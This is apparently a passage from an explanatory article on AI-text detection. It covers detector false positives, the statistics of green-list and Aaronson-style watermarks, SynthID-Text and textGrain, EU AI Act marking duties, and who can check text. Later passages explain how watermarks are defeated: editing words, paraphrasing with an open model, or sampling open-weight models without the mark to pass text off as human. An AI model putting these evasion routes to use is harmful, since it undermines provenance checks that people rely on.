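Detectors can also produce more false positives as human writing changes from what they were trained on. A small classifier that Ren and colleagues trained on abstracts from 2010 wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from that year and 27% of those from 2020. Commercial detectors have far more training data, and Pangram seems to have handled the change so far, since its estimates for recent abstracts were close to those of the adaptive method.

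Detector companies can generate text from each new chatbot, but they can't easily collect text from after 2022 that they're sure people wrote. They could pay writers and supervise them, but people may write differently for a detector company than for themselves.

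## What do watermarks add?

A watermark can show that text came from a particular company's models even if it reads exactly like a person's writing. The company uses a secret key to settle the model's random choices between words, then uses the same key to check a text for them. The check doesn't depend on the model's style, so it needs no examples of human writing and doesn't fail when a new model writes differently. But it only works if whoever runs the model adds the watermark, and so far few people can use the checking tools.

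Watermark detectors use a key, which is extra information that ordinary detectors don't have. Without the key, watermarked text may be impossible to tell from human text, so watermarks don't contradict the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved.

### Counting green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that many later ones build on. Before the model picks each token, a program seeds a random number generator with the previous token and uses it to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The lists change with the previous token, so no word is always green. The program then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token, and the decoder samples as usual.

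Suppose "night" and "summer" are green after "It rained all", while "day" and "Tuesday" are red. At temperature 1, the two green words have a combined probability of 34%. Setting δ = 2 multiplies their weights by e<sup>2</sup>, about 7.4, and raises their combined probability to 79%. The boost makes hardly any difference when one token is nearly certain. If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% after "Barack" and is red, it keeps a probability of at least 99.3%.

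To check a text, a detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, which doesn't require the model. A person who doesn't know the lists will hit green tokens only by chance. If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, and G of the text's T tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For a 200-token text and γ = 0.5, a human writer should use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which takes at least 129 green tokens. Human text reaches that count by chance about 3 times in 100,000. They tested the scheme with δ = 2 on 200-token continuations of news articles by the base model OPT-1.3B. The continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens, or a z of 8.4, and they detected 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were very predictable passages, typically ones the model had memorised.

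That false positive rate is calculated, while Pangram and GPTZero have to estimate theirs from samples of human writing. It should be the same for a novelist and a student writing in a second language. The calculation assumes that each token is independently green or not, which repetition can violate. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that names him fifty times gets fifty green tokens from one random assignment. The usual remedy is to count each distinct pair of tokens only once, as *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) does in its study of seven text watermarks.

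### Changing only the source of randomness

The green list makes some words more likely than the model alone would make them, which can make the text worse. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a method that avoids this. For each candidate token with probability p, the program uses the key and the preceding text to compute a random-looking number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest r<sup>1/p</sup>.

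Suppose the numbers for "day", "night", "summer" and "Tuesday" are 0.30, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.90. Raising each to the power 1/p gives about 0.15, 0.45, 0.03 and 0.004, so the program writes "night". Different preceding text produces different numbers, and over many draws the program writes "day" 63.7% of the time, as it would in ordinary sampling.

A detector with the key can recalculate r for every token in a text. The average r is 0.5 in human text and tends to be higher in watermarked text, because tokens with a high r are more likely to be chosen.

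SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, works on the same principle but chooses each word through a tournament. The decoder draws several candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can enter more than once. The key assigns each candidate a number, and the candidate with the higher number in each pair advances to the next round. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes a stronger setting of SynthID-Text that does change the probabilities.

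Even the milder setting can make repeated answers to one prompt more alike, because the same key and the same preceding text always produce the same numbers. The developer can avoid this by varying the seed.

There is little sign that readers notice the watermark. Google compared ratings of nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version on two models and found that it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. On code, the watermark lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points, and the detector did little better than chance.

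A watermark that doesn't change a chatbot's word probabilities won't remove its stylistic habits. A model that overuses "underscores" will still overuse it, so a watermark check and a detector such as Pangram provide largely separate evidence. A prompt that hides the chatbot's usual style shouldn't remove the watermark. Watermarks could therefore help identify text like the imitated scientific passages in Epoch AI's test, where each detector missed about a quarter of them.

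### Who marks text, and who can check it

The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50, outputs must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated" (The Next Web, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide as EU transparency rules take effect*). Systems that only help with editing and don't substantially change the input are exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

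Around 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the 82 that signed the part for providers. The code accepts watermarking as one technique among several, so a signature doesn't show that a company watermarks its text.

| Company | Text it watermarks | Who can check a text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public check for pasted text |
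| Anthropic | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, in phases since October 2026; API customers can opt in | Researchers first |

Anthropic began by watermarking models launched on or after 2 August and has since added older ones, as far back as Claude Opus 3. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a user changes the temperature or top-p. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, independent researchers and educational organisations. A university can ask for access, but the detector isn't open to any teacher who wants to check an essay.

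OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company's public checking tool takes images, audio and PDFs, but OpenAI doesn't list plain text as a supported format. The entry for Google's check is less certain because it comes from a guide by the proofreading company Vappingo. Google has released the SynthID-Text code, but the code alone doesn't let anyone test whether text was watermarked with Gemini's private key.

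*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Aaronson welcomed the law but was disappointed that the public still has no effective detection tools.

Restricted access also makes the companies' assurances hard to check. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify a user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and see which key matched a text, and that no outside test could rule this out. They don't claim that any company does this. They want independent audits, and matched outputs with and without the watermark.

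### What a result can prove

OpenAI's results are much weaker than those from the 2023 experiment. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's test catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches only 17%. At that setting, the test would wrongly flag far more human texts than Pangram 4, whose published false positive rate is 0.0041%. A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more watermarked text.

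The design of textGrain, OpenAI's method, may explain part of the weakness. It limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark can use up, which makes the output less repetitive. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this limit also makes detection harder.

Editing does so much damage because the key's number for each word depends on the words before it. Changing one word spoils the check at several positions. If a scheme used the four preceding words, changing a random quarter of the words in a text would leave only about 24% of the positions intact. Kirchenbauer's scheme uses just one preceding token, so edits damage it less. In a strict version that forbids red tokens, a 1,000-token text would still have a z of 6.3 after someone who knew the lists changed 200 tokens.

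The makers also acknowledge limits that better statistics can't remove. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work. After "Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark has no choice of words to influence. Much code is like this, and short texts contain too few choices.

A positive result means only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, even if a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that a press release Claude only cleaned up could also test positive. Anthropic says proofreading corrections might be too few to register, depending on the length of the text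 and how heavily Claude edited it.

A negative result proves even less, because each provider has its own key. Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT or Gemini. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies hosting the same open model. Checking a suspicious text would then take a hundred detectors. If each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would flag a human text would be 63%. At Kirchenbauer's rate of 3 in 100,000, it would be about 0.3%.

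### Narrower models are harder to watermark

A watermark depends on the model having a choice between words, and post-training tends to leave it with fewer such choices. In Aaronson's method, the number r for a chosen word averages 1/(1 + p), where p is the word's probability. The average is 0.91 for a word with a probability of 10%, but it falls to 0.5, the same as in human text, when the word is certain to be chosen.

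This table applies the formula to "It rained all", assuming every word in a text offers the same four-way choice. The last column gives the text length at which the average is four standard deviations above the average for human text.

| Temperature | Average r | Words needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 175 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the text needed to detect a watermark about five times as long. Post-training can concentrate probability in much the same way, so it should weaken a watermark even at the same temperature.

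*WatME* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) measured this with the base model Llama 2 7B and a tuned version of it, Vicuna 7B. The table shows the AUROC for the green list and for Gumbel, a method related to Aaronson's.

| Task | Watermark | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Green list | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| School mathematics | Gumbel | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Factual questions | Green list | 0.84 | 0.74 |
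| Factual questions | Gumbel | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Web text | Green list | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Web text | Gumbel | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The watermark was usually harder to detect in the tuned model's text. Chen and colleagues also found that the tuned model's word choices were much more predictable on the mathematics and factual questions, which fits the explanation. But the green list worked equally well on web text from both models, so tuning may make the watermark only slightly harder to detect in an ordinary essay.

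The Gumbel results need some caution. The watermark raised the base model's perplexity on web text from 4.8 to 39.9, which shouldn't happen if the method leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the sampling settings probably differed. The experiment also covers only one pair of small models. Vicuna's developers tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, without RLHF, so these results can't show what preference training adds.

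The tuned model's narrower range of word choices also limited the watermark's side effects. The green list halved the base model's accuracy in mathematics, from 11.2% to 5.6%, but lowered the tuned model's only from 17.5% to 13.9%.

Model size may matter for a similar reason. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) had models rewrite existing text to watermark it. Larger models produced better text at any given watermark strength. But only small models could reach the highest strengths, perhaps because larger models are more certain about the next word.

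Narrowing therefore helps likelihood methods such as Binoculars but leaves less room for a watermark. Current detectors mostly miss base-model text, but a watermark works well in it.

### Models that anyone can run

That advantage is of little use if nobody adds the watermark. All these methods work in the decoder, not the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also runs the decoder, so they can use ordinary sampling instead. One such model is the base version of Llama-3-8B, whose continuations GPTZero and Pangram rated as almost certainly human. Google's free code would let a user watermark the model's output, but someone who wants to pass that output off as their own has good reason not to.

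An open model can also remove the watermark from another model's text. Chen and colleagues used Llama 2 13B Chat to paraphrase answers that carried a green-list watermark. The AUROC for detecting the watermark fell from 0.89 to 0.75 on mathematics and from 0.92 to 0.53, almost chance, on factual questions. Because a tuned model wrote the paraphrases, they may well have a chatbot's style, which an ordinary detector could still catch. A continuation from an unwatermarked base model lacks both the watermark and that style.
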